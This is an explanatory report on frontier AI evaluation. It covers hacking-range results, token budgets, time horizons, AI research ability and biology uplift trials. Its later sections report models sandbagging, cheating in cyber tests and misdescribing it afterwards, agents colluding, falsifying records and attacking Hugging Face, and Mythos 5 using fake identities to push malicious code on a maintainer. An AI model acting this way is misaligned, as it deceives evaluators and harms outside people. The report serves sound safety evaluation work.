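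Automated security software was running, but no person or AI system was watching the network and responding to alarms. The median successful run of GPT-6.2 Astra lasted more than 15 hours, so a competent security team would have had that long to notice it. Irregular's results suggest that the lack of active defenders matters, because GPT-6 Astra scored only 52% on challenges that required evading detection, about the same as GPT-5.6 Sol's 51%.

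AISI had also switched off the models' safeguards and one of the network's security features, which did not work well in the simulation. The machines lacked updates issued from September 2026 onward. These conditions made the task easier than it would be for an attacker using the public version of the model against a well-run company. Other conditions may have made it harder. The models had no internet access, and the network had no real users, no cloud services and none of the neglected old equipment that often gives attackers a way in.

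AISI describes its results as "a floor, not a ceiling". That is right for the models' ability, since a better scaffold, a larger budget or a human guide could improve their performance. But the models might do less damage to a real company than the results suggest, because it may have defenders.

Irregular reached a more cautious conclusion about GPT-6 Astra. It found that the model could exploit serious flaws in a range of targets but did not succeed against "fully hardened targets". Both findings may be correct, because the evaluators used different targets and perhaps different budgets, and "hardened" has no agreed meaning. The findings still matter for thresholds because OpenAI defines its "Critical" level partly by attacks on hardened targets, and AISI believes its own results support OpenAI's rating of both Astra models at that level.

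### What a larger budget changes

The median run of GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy used 73.1 million tokens. AISI's standard limit for single challenges had long been 2.5 million, which would have stopped that run about 3% of the way through.

Such limits keep tests affordable and make models comparable. For years they also did little harm. UK AISI explains that older models lost track of what they were doing or failed to recover from mistakes, so extra tokens mostly added cost. Newer models use the extra tokens well. In July 2026, AISI's *More compute, more capability* presented results from runs with budgets ranging from small to very large. The underlying research paper, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* by McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, covers up to 12 models and seven benchmarks in software engineering, mathematics, medicine and cybersecurity.

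About 8% of AISI's single hacking challenges were solved only with a budget of at least 10 million tokens. Raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on software engineering tasks by about 25%. On a medical benchmark, however, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. AISI's explanation is that extra computing helps most where the model can check its own work, for example by running a program to test it. Hacking constantly provides this kind of feedback, so low-budget results are especially unreliable for hacking tasks.

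The institute also found that tasks that take a skilled person longer require more tokens. Agents use thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute, millions on one that takes an hour and billions on one that takes a week. A fixed token limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. No model AISI had tested by then completed The Last Ones with a limit below 30 million tokens.

For the best models in the study, raising the token budget from 2.5 million to 50 million increased the length of cyber task they could do with 80% reliability from roughly 2 hours to 14. For models released over the previous year, the trend in task length was about 60% steeper at the larger budget, because newer models gained more from the extra tokens. For example, a trend 60% steeper would shorten a doubling time of four months to two and a half. Two evaluators using different budgets could therefore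 both measure the models correctly and still give a government quite different forecasts.

AISI argues that evaluators should show how ability rises with the token budget instead of reporting a single score. A score that is still rising when the test ends is only a lower bound. This is sound advice, but decision-makers also need to know which part of the curve matters, and that depends on the attacker. At the prices AISI quotes for Claude Opus 4.6, 100 million tokens cost about 85 dollars, so the 2.5-million-token limit corresponds to roughly 2 dollars. Few criminals hoping for a large ransom would stop after spending that. A budget of billions of tokens, at about 850 dollars per billion, might deter a teenager but not a state.

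Large budgets are also expensive for evaluators, who must repeat each run many times on many tasks. AISI is trying to forecast high-budget results from cheaper runs and to find the smallest budget at which a model's performance stops improving.

### How far open-weight models lag

All the models that set records on these ranges are closed, meaning their developers keep the weights private and can monitor users or withdraw access. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, run it and modify it, including to remove its safeguards. The time open-weight models take to catch up therefore roughly measures how long defenders have before an ability becomes available without restrictions.

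In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag between open-weight and leading closed models at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. AISI tests an open-weight model, finds a leading closed model that performed about as well, and counts the months between their release dates. GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in June 2026, matched Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, on single challenges, a lag of four months. On the ranges, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, a lag of almost seven months.

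The larger figure may better reflect real attacks, because a range tests the whole sequence of an attack, but AISI considers it the weaker evidence because it has so few ranges. AISI also put little effort into improving the open-weight models' performance, so it has probably underestimated them slightly. The open-weight models were cheaper to run. A full-length range run cost about $85 with either Claude model, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese model, though V4-Pro did worse on The Last Ones.

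A model can be only slightly behind the frontier in time and still be much less capable. GLM-5.2 matched models from February, but Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had moved the frontier far ahead in April. In the same month as AISI's estimate, the institute and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it significantly below the most recent frontier models. It was still stronger than GLM-5.2, and according to the news site The Decoder, its safeguards did not stop it from helping with attacks.

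GPT-6.2 Astra launched in November 2026. If the 4-to-7-month lag held, an open-weight model would match it between March and June 2027. AISI warns against this kind of extrapolation because nobody knows whether open-weight developers can reproduce the recent jumps as quickly as they reproduced the earlier, smaller ones.

### Time horizons

Scores on different tests are hard to compare, and a score near 100% cannot rise much further. METR's time horizon partly avoids these problems by measuring ability in terms of task length. The time horizon is how long a human expert would need for a task that the model completes with a stated probability, usually 50% or 80%.

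To calculate it, METR first pays skilled people to do the tasks and records how long they take. It then runs the model on the same tasks and fits a curve to its successes and failures. The curve can be written as

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*k*)

where *t* is the human time for the task, *h* is the 50% time horizon and *k* describes how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. Take an invented model with *h* = 4 hours and *k* = 1. It has a 50% chance at a four-hour task, an 80% chance at a one-hour task and a 20% chance at a 16-hour task. Its 50% horizon is four hours and its 80% horizon is one hour, so a headline that gives only one number can mislead by a factor of four.

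AISI applies the same idea to its hacking challenges. It estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from September 2025, would succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. The estimate assumes that the model is given 2.5 million tokens and that the tasks are similar to those in AISI's suite.

The horizon measures task difficulty, though it is often misread as the time an agent can work unattended. Agents are typically several times faster than people at the tasks they complete. An agent with a 50% horizon of two hours may reliably complete some two-hour tasks and reliably fail others. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

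Horizons have grown so fast that evaluators have struggled to find long enough tasks. In March 2026, METR (2026) had about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours, and its estimates were often uncertain by a factor of two in either direction. In May it warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. AISI had the same difficulty with cyber tasks. Only six of its challenges took an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time, even with the 2.5-million-token limit. Without that limit, success rates were too high for AISI to calculate a horizon. AISI therefore kept the limit so that it could compare models over time, although it knew this understated their abilities. Its longest challenge as of May took 12 hours, so the 14-hour horizon in its July study is probably extrapolated.

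METR has since added much longer tasks and published the resulting update in November as *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the news outlet The Information, reports that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. That is about tenfold growth per year. For cyber tasks, AISI's estimate of the doubling time fell from 8 months in November 2025 to 4.7 months in February 2026, which raises the yearly growth from less than threefold to nearly sixfold. The two models released in April then exceeded even the faster trend.

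A week-long horizon does not mean that a model can replace an employee for a week. METR's original tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and results a program can check. The human times also come from people new to the project, who work more slowly than someone who knows it well. METR found that models do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result instead of running an automatic check. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) of the research organisation Epoch AI tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the organisation's standard for an employee.

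This limitation is less reassuring for cyber risk than for office work. A program can check whether a break-in succeeded, so hacking is more like the clean tasks than most jobs are.

### Can a model do AI research?

Evaluators pay special attention to whether a model can do AI research, because one that could might greatly speed up the development of more capable models. UK AISI's autonomy tests include simplified versions of this work. Research tasks are easiest to test when the goal is to improve a number. In the NanoGPT speedrun, a well-known programming contest, entrants compete to train a small language model to a fixed quality in the shortest time. METR uses a variant, the Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, to test how well a model can do this kind of engineering.

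A strong result there shows skill at one part of research, so METR combines it with other evidence. When it assessed Claude Mythos 5.2 before release, METR (2026) also sent Anthropic a questionnaire and interviewed one of its researchers. It judged the model substantially better than the earlier Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable results, but unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research and development. Much of this evidence came from Anthropic, which also reviewed and edited METR's summary before METR approved the final text. METR received no payment for the work.

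Tasks without a checkable result need human judges. For the November update, METR had models design new AI evaluations, and its staff scored the designs. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These are better tests of research judgement than a speedrun, but they are slow, and the result depends on the taste of a few people at one organisation.

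AI with weak judgement could still speed up research considerably. If people spend a fraction *f* of their research time on checkable work and AI reduces that time to almost nothing, research goes about 1/(1 − *f*) times as fast. That is twice as fast if *f* is a half and ten times as fast if *f* is nine tenths, with people still making every judgement. A model can therefore fail every judgement test while its developer's research accelerates sharply, so evaluators have to study the developer as well as the model to detect the acceleration. METR did so at Anthropic in autumn 2026 and, in a heavily redacted report, estimated that AI might be doubling the pace of the company's progress.

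## Testing what a model adds to a person's ability: biological and chemical risks

A model can attack a computer network on its own, but making a biological or chemical weapon requires physical work, equipment and materials. Evaluators of these risks therefore mostly measure how much a model helps a person. They focus on novices because novices far outnumber trained virologists and because lack of expertise has long been one of the main barriers to making such weapons.

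### Uplift as a difference and as a ratio

To measure uplift, researchers compare people who have the model and the internet with similar people who have only the internet, ideally assigning them to the two groups at random. If *p*₁ is the share of people who succeed with the model and *p*₀ the share who succeed without it, there are two obvious ways to report the uplift:

difference = *p*₁ − *p*₀

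ratio = *p*₁ / *p*₀

Suppose that 1 in 1,000 novices can complete a very hard task with the internet alone, and 5 in 1,000 can with a model. The ratio of the success rates is 5, which sounds alarming, but the difference is 0.4 percentage points, which sounds negligible. If the model raises the success rate on an easier task from 60% to 80%, the ratio is only 1.33, but the difference is 20 percentage points.

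Multiplying the difference by the number of people who try gives the number of extra successes, which is 4 per 1,000 people on the hard task and 200 per 1,000 on the easier one. The ratio is more useful to someone who has an estimate of the risk without AI and wants to know what to multiply it by. Neither number means much without the base rate *p*₀ and a description of the task. The task matters because four extra people who can make a dangerous pathogen would matter far more than 200 who can keep ordinary cells alive.

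Some studies report an odds ratio instead. The odds are the successes divided by the failures, so a success rate of 80% means odds of 4. The odds ratio is close to the ratio of success rates when success is rare, but much further from 1 when success is common. In the easier task above, the success rate rises by only a third, but the odds rise from 1.5 to 4, an odds ratio of 2.7.

Uplift is how much a model adds to a person's ability, and it depends on more than the information the model can provide. A model that answers an expert's questions perfectly may still add little to a novice's ability if the same information is on the internet, or if the novice doesn't know what to ask or can't tell a right answer from a wrong one. A model with no more information than a textbook could add a lot if it finds the relevant passage when the novice gets stuck.

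Uplift also differs from what a model can do by itself. OpenAI worked with Red Queen Bio, a biosecurity start-up, to test how well a model could propose laboratory experiments, analyse the results and improve on them. A good result in such a test is evidence of the model's scientific ability, but an untrained person may not be able to use that ability.

Researchers cannot measure uplift by having people develop real weapons. Bengio and colleagues explain that even a study of AI assistance with weapons development could break national security laws or international treaties. Researchers therefore often rely on harmless proxy tasks, which are informative only as far as they resemble the real work.

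### Exam questions, experts and written plans

Knowledge tests give the weakest evidence of uplift. In AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, people with doctorates or equivalent experience averaged 48% on the institute's chemistry questions and 38% on its biology questions. In 2024, AISI tested the first model that outscored the biologists. By the end of 2025, models were far ahead of the experts in biology and catching up fast in chemistry. AISI calls knowledge "far from sufficient" for matching the laboratory support that PhD researchers can give.

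The Virology Capabilities Test comes closer to laboratory work, because its questions are about troubleshooting experiments that have gone wrong. Many people had expected this to require years of experience. Luca Righetti, writing for METR (2026), notes that o3, an OpenAI model from early 2025, outperformed 94% of virology experts on questions in their own specialities. But experts write such questions and include the relevant details in the correct terms. A novice may not know which details are relevant, or even that the experiment has failed.

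Zhang, Knight and colleagues tested what novices do with this knowledge by giving 57 of them biology problems to solve at a computer (*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, 2026). The team came mainly from Scale AI, which supplies data and tests to AI developers, and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. Participants answered about 5% of the problems correctly with the internet alone, and just over 17% with several leading models from 2025. The paper's headline result is that novices with models were "4.16× more accurate", but this figure is an odds ratio (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). The ratio of the two accuracy rates is about 3.5.

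On the Virology Capabilities Test, the novices scored 5.1% without models and 27.7% with them, while experts without models scored 22.2%. The higher score does not make a novice with a model as capable as a virologist, since the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and answering questions is a small part of a virologist's job.

Two other results help separate uplift from knowledge. On a molecular biology test, a model working alone scored 49%, but novices using models scored only 25%, about half as much. On a long virology task, Zhang and colleagues gave all participants the key scientific paper, and those with models then did no better than those without (53% against 58%). They suspect that the paper removed most of the advantage of having a model, since participants no longer had to find the information. They also accidentally left out part of the instructions for this task, which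 makes the result less reliable.

The study has other weaknesses. The ten participants without a science background alternated between working with and without models instead of being assigned to each condition at random. The other 47 typically did one task each. A few participants found questions from two of the tests online. These problems make the exact size of the uplift doubtful, but they probably don't fully explain an effect that appeared on seven of the eight tests.

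In a plan-writing trial, people draft a plan for a whole project and graders judge whether it would work. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) describes one that Anthropic ran. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources, while the others could also use Claude with its safeguards removed. Deloitte, a consulting firm, graded the plans against detailed criteria. The institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from AI, found no such trial at the six other developers it examined.

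Bengio and colleagues describe the models' help in Anthropic's study as substantial. In a group of ten, however, one exceptional participant can raise the average score by several percentage points. Plans also earn marks for steps that their writers might be unable to carry out. Anthropic had experts look for dangerous abilities in the same generation of models, and they found increased risk in some parts of the process. But according to The Stack, a technology news site, Anthropic concluded that the models still made "critical errors that would have prevented real-world success for many actors".

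### Novices in a laboratory

The strongest type of evidence comes from randomised trials that measure what novices achieve in a laboratory. Earlier trials of this kind had ten participants or fewer. In the summer of 2025, the research organisation Active Site ran one with 153 participants, most of them undergraduates with very little laboratory experience. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the results.

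The participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. One group of 76 could use the internet but not AI tools. The other group of 77 could use the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally screen for dangerous requests. Both groups attempted five tasks that together resemble the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus as a stand-in. The judges did not know which participants had used AI.

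The researchers had announced in advance that their main measure would be how many people completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with models (5.2%) did so, and five without them (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore consistent with models cutting the success rate to about a quarter, and also with models multiplying it by more than two and a half. If two more people in the model group had succeeded, the ratio would have been about 1.2.

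Hong and colleagues had planned the trial assuming that 18.8% of participants would succeed without models and 40.4% with them. Forecasters and subject experts had predicted 12% and 27%. Because so few people succeeded in either group, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would have meant a rise from 6.6% to about 12%. The lack of a significant difference is therefore weak evidence that the models had no effect, but decent evidence against the large effect that many people expected.

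Some other results favoured the models. More people with models succeeded at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%). This difference was just short of statistical significance overall, but it was significant among those who attended nearly every session. When the researchers divided the tasks into 22 steps, the model group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. They also combined the data from all five tasks and estimated that models would multiply success at a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the measure they had announced in advance.

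The way each study reports uplift can change how these results look:

| Result | Without models | With models | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer problems (Zhang and colleagues) | about 5% | just over 17% | about 12 points | about 3.5 |
| Growing cells (Hong and colleagues) | 55.3% | 68.8% | 13.5 points | 1.25 |
| All three core tasks (Hong and colleagues) | 6.6% | 5.2% | −1.4 points | 0.79 |

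Models helped slightly more with growing cells than with the computer problems when measured by the difference, but far less when measured by the ratio. Someone citing only one column could therefore claim either that models help more in the laboratory or that they help less.

The trial may have understated what the models could do. Participants had only four hours of training with them, and 40% of the model group never uploaded an image, although a photograph of a failed experiment might have gotten them better advice. But people who used the models more did not do noticeably better at growing cells, which suggests that more use alone would not have produced much more uplift. Between the second week and the eighth, people with models lost some confidence in them, while people without models became more convinced that AI would have helped. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource.

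In other ways, the trial made success easier than it would be for a criminal. The organisers supplied a fully equipped laboratory and all the materials, and participants did not have to combine the separate tasks into one project. Both groups had these advantages, so they affect the estimate of what novices can achieve more than they affect the comparison between the groups.

### Skill, materials or bad advice

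The low success rates in both groups revived an argument about what stops novices. Some people point to tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that comes from experience and is hard to write down, and to the difficulty of getting equipment and regulated materials. If these are the main obstacles, a model that gives better advice changes little. Others argue that the necessary skills are more ordinary, and that models now provide much of the troubleshooting that novices lack.

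In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (SecureBio, October 2026), Jia, Bostock and Mak object to treating tacit knowledge as a single barrier. They estimate that a novice can learn basic manual techniques in days with a teacher or weeks without one. Learning to follow a long procedure correctly and recognise common failures takes weeks to months, and learning to diagnose a failure that nobody has documented takes years. They argue that the simplest route to misuse needs only the basic skills.

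The laboratory trial partly supports them. Hong and colleagues had expected growing cells to be difficult because people traditionally learn it from a mentor. Yet more than half of the novices without AI succeeded, which weakens the claim that a lack of tacit skill stops novices, but also means that most of them did not need a model for that task. Only nine of 153 people, however, finished the complete set of core tasks in eight weeks, and they worked in a laboratory that someone else had stocked.

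*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a November 2026 reanalysis by Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and others at SecureBio and the research organisation RAND, gives a different explanation for many of the failures. It draws on the model group's conversations and notebooks from the DNA task, in which participants had to make certain choices at a computer before starting the laboratory work. The original analysis counted 56 people as having chosen correctly. Only 12 of them completed the task, which suggested that most lacked the manual skill. The notebooks showed that only 29 had used choices that could have worked, so the success rate among people with a workable plan was 41%, not 21%.

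Models had often given wrong advice about these choices. If all 60 people who requested materials had chosen correctly and then succeeded at the same 41% rate, about 25 would have completed the task instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, because people who spotted the right choices may also have been more careful in the laboratory. Still, some of the failures that looked like clumsiness were caused by the models' wrong advice, and developers can fix that much faster than a novice can gain years of experience.

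Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these errors and answer badly worded questions better. They suggest that a new trial could show greater uplift. However, testing the newer models on the old questions measures their knowledge, which is the weakest kind of evidence of how much they help people. Novices may ask the newer models different questions or ignore correct answers.

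AISI has published more direct evidence. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*, the institute's internal studies showed that novices using a language model can complete difficult hands-on laboratory work. AISI also found models significantly more helpful than PhD-level experts at troubleshooting experiments. This supports the view that models can supply missing expertise. But the reported finding does not include how many novices would have succeeded without the model, which is needed to calculate uplift.

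None of these trials tests the claim about materials. Active Site gave its participants all the materials they needed, and the computer-based studies required none. A government that relies on the difficulty of getting materials needs evidence about suppliers and their checks on customers, which no test of a model can provide.

Tacit skill now looks like a weaker barrier than it did when the trial's results came out in February 2026. But much of the evidence for this comes from SecureBio, whose staff helped write Zhang and colleagues' study and both later analyses. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, partly funded the trial and had a representative on its advisory board, but had no control over the design.

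The argument about novices also does not cover people who already have some training. Righetti, a senior author of the trial, wants researchers to start designing trials with teams of experts, who may need much less help to become dangerous. Such trials are harder to run because experts are difficult to recruit and success is harder to define for new research than for an established procedure.

### What "could not rule out" means

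Several developers made their decisions in 2025 before they had any of the laboratory results. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 that May, it applied a stricter set of safeguards, its AI Safety Level 3 protections, because it said it could no longer "confidently rule out" that its most advanced model would help people with a basic scientific or technical background to develop such weapons. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that the company was unsure whether it could rule the risk out (*New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*).

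OpenAI and Google DeepMind took similar steps. Bengio and colleagues report that OpenAI treated ChatGPT Agent and the reasoning version of GPT-5 as "High" capability as a precaution, although the company lacked "definitive evidence". Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think triggered an early warning for chemical and biological risks, and Google DeepMind added protections.

In each case, the developer had lost an argument for safety. While models did worse than experts on knowledge tests, a developer could argue that a model lacking the necessary knowledge could not teach it. Once models matched the experts, this argument no longer worked. That did not prove that the models gave dangerous help, because giving such help requires more than knowledge. Righetti describes the change as the loss of a clear "no". A developer that "could not rule out" dangerous help had not found that its model could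 provide it.

The phrase can also be too easy to satisfy, since no experiment can exclude every possible amount of help. Ho and Berg, writing for Epoch AI, questioned how Anthropic had reached its conclusion and whether such tests even measure the risk of amateurs making bioweapons. The claim is testable only if it states how much uplift would be too much. A trial then rules out that amount, for the people and tasks studied, if the top of the confidence interval is below it.

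By this standard, the trial's main result rules out a fivefold increase from mid-2025 models, because its interval ends at 2.62, but does not rule out a doubling. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters judged that if a future repeat of the trial found a fivefold uplift, the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would double. They may have expected a smaller rise in outbreaks than in laboratory success because novices face other barriers and some outbreaks would not involve novices.

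Ruling out a doubling would take a much larger trial. With a base rate of 6.6%, a trial would need about 460 people per group, by a standard approximation, to have an 80% chance of excluding it, even if the models gave no help. That is six times the size of Active Site's trial, which cost $1.9 million. If half of the participants could succeed without AI, about 35 people per group would be enough. Researchers can therefore get precise answers with smaller trials by choosing easier tasks, but results on those tasks are weaker evidence about the rare abilities that matter most. Giving participants more time to finish hard tasks, as Hong and colleagues suggest, would also raise the base rate.

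A convincing trial would also need participants who resemble the people in the threat model, enough training for them to use the models well, and tasks that cover the real bottlenecks. It would have to test current models, which is hard because new ones come out so quickly. Righetti notes that developers typically have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and its planned release, and that four new frontier models came out during the eight-week trial. He proposes running trials about twice a year to check whether the quicker tests still predict what people can do. He would accept this delay in testing only where a developer can tighten safeguards after release, which excludes models with published weights.

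A developer testing for chemical weapons risks would have less earlier research to use. Bengio and colleagues found that evaluators had paid less attention to chemical risks than to biological ones, and both Zhang's computer-based problems and Active Site's laboratory tasks were about biology. A novice's success at growing cells is little evidence of whether the same person could carry out a chemical synthesis, so neither study can rule out that a model would help with one.

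## Why a test result can mislead

The biology trials are one example of the evaluation gap that Bengio and colleagues reported between pre-release tests and real use. The gap has several causes.

A test can fail to measure the ability it is named after. In June 2026, METR (2026) ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, including some centred on research and development. The model solved some tasks that no public model METR had evaluated had solved. Yet on a separate, more open-ended research task, it chose poor measures of success and misjudged which information mattered. A model can be very good at reaching a goal someone else has set but bad at choosing one, which is a large part of research.

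A test can also measure a relevant ability accurately but fail to predict what happens in use. Before Active Site's trial, a model had outscored most virologists on written questions. In the trial, novices with models did no better on the core tasks than novices without them.

Sometimes nobody anticipates the failure. In July 2026, AISI tested how well models could hack a simulated network. One model invented online identities and used them to pressure a real person, which AISI had never seen a model do.

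Running the same tests more often would not close the gap in any of these cases, because repetition makes a score more precise without making it more relevant.

### Errors in both directions

Some errors make a model look less able than it is. Evaluators may prompt it badly or give it poor tools, so it fails at something it could otherwise do. A tight computing budget has the same effect, as AISI's cyber tests showed.

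The model may also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. AISI found that models can sometimes do this when prompted to, but had no evidence that they do so spontaneously, according to *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), a summary of AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* by the law firm CMS. That finding dates from December 2025, before any of the models that set records in 2026. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) treats sandbagging as a possible route to catastrophic harm, though it judges that the company's safeguards would probably limit the damage. Evaluators can often fix weak elicitation by trying harder, but a sandbagging model might keep failing, so they also need ways to detect sandbagging. AISI has compared ten detection methods.

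Other errors make a model look more able than it is. The answers may have been in its training data, or it may find them online during the test. It may take a shortcut, such as extracting the hidden string from the testing software without breaking into anything. And in a hacking test with no defenders, it may succeed with an attack that a real security team would stop.

When a developer uses a test result to declare a model safe, errors that understate the model's ability matter most. Leaked answers could only have helped the model, so they do not weaken the claim if the model failed anyway, but poor prompts or sandbagging could invalidate it. For a claim that a model is dangerous, errors that overstate ability matter most, and a mistake usually leads to an unnecessary restriction on a useful product.

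A high score is reassuring, rather than worrying, when a developer relies on a model to check other models' work or to do safety research. In these cases, a shortcut that inflates the score is a safety problem too. AISI considers cheating especially dangerous in safety research because success is hard to verify.

### What twelve failures show

Suppose a model attempts a task 12 times, in independent runs, and fails every time. If its chance of success in each run is *p*, the chance of 12 failures is (1 − *p*)¹². The highest success rate that the result still allows at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

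(1 − *p*)¹² = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/12) ≈ 0.22

A model that succeeds 22% of the time would fail all 12 runs of a test one time in twenty. An attacker who made five attempts with such a model would have a 71% chance of succeeding at least once.

More runs lower the limit slowly. After *n* failures in a row, the limit is roughly 3/*n*, so 60 failures bring it to about 5%, and getting it below 1% takes 299. At the median cost of a GPT-6.2 Astra run on AISI's hardest range, 299 runs would cost about $50,000. Running them one after another would take more than six months.

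The calculation assumes that the runs are independent, but often they are not. If every run fails because a tool is broken or because the model is deliberately failing, the 12 runs provide no more evidence than one, and a single failure is consistent with a true success rate of up to 95%.

The limit also applies only to the method that the evaluators used. An attacker will look for the best method available, so the number that matters for safety is

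ability = the highest of *p*₁, *p*₂, *p*₃, …

where each *p* is the success rate with a different combination of prompts, tools and computing budget. Failures with the first method put a limit on *p*₁ and on nothing else. Had AISI recorded a thousand failures on The Last Ones with its old limit of 2.5 million tokens, it could have concluded that the success rate was below 0.3%. That would have been correct for that limit. With 100 million tokens, Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in three of its first ten attempts.

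Tests of safeguards have the same weakness. In February 2026, AISI described an automated technique for producing universal jailbreaks, which are inputs that get past a model's safeguards on many different requests. The technique worked against the best-defended systems. Even if many earlier red-team attempts had failed, they would not have ruled out a successful attack like this one.

A developer who claims a model cannot do something therefore also has to argue that nobody is likely to find a much better method while the model is in use. METR said it could not set an upper limit on Mythos 5's ability with its 38 tasks. It judged the model probably unable to automate long research projects, based partly on past trends and information supplied by Anthropic.

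### Cheating in AISI's cyber tests

In July 2026, AISI published a study of how often models cheat in its hacking challenges. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as reaching a goal through an action that is outside the task's scope or that the rules forbid. The definition does not require an intention to deceive. Nobody had prompted the models to cheat, and an automated monitor searched the records of their reasoning and actions for attempts. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, gives the rates for 475 runs of each model:

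| Model | Developer | Runs with a detected attempt to cheat |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | 7.8% |

Together that is about 11% of runs. Each rate has a margin of error of two or three percentage points, so the differences among the OpenAI models may be due to chance, but the gap between the top and bottom of the table probably is not. The monitor may also have missed some attempts, so the true rates could be higher. AISI found no clear relationship between how capable a model is and how often it cheats, and suspects that how a developer trains a model matters more than its capability.

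When asked afterwards, the models did not reliably acknowledge that they had cheated, and they described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. Some may have misunderstood the rules. Their written reasoning was also an unreliable guide because it often did not mention the cheating.

These are rates of attempted cheating. AISI reviews the records of its published evaluations by hand and, to the best of its knowledge, has not counted a successful cheat as a success. But the review takes time that evaluators may not have before a release, and they must still decide how to score the runs in which the model cheated. Suppose that in 100 runs a model solves 40 tasks without cheating, cheats on 12 and fails 48. Its success rate is 52% if the cheated runs count as successes, 40% if they count as failures and about 45% if the evaluators drop them. None of these is clearly right, because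 nobody knows what the model would have done without the shortcut. Evaluators usually count cheats as failures, which can understate the model's ability. According to AISI, cheating significantly affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, and in the worst case it can invalidate a result.

A configuration mistake made one challenge in the study impossible. The model working on it kept looking for a way to cheat and eventually ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's testing systems, which set off a security alert. The attempt did no damage, but AISI acknowledged that it could have succeeded against less secure systems.

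### Harm caused by testing

Other tests did reach real targets that month. OpenAI was running agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which they must exploit known software flaws. Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the benchmark scored them. Agents had also falsified small parts of roughly 7% of the records that the investigators examined. Evaluators depend on such records to catch cheating, so even a small rate is worrying.

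On 28 July, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of seven models on a hacking challenge. In ten runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project, using fake identities to press a maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of lasting harm, but admitted that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

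AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber safeguards, both standard practice. It had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unauthorised actions in nine of the 43 Mythos 5 runs, or 21%. That figure is hard to generalise from because the runs were not independent. One agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used. OpenAI's runs were not independent either.

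Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases from the company's own testing in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Their instructions described a simulation with no internet connection, but a configuration mistake had connected the models to the open internet.

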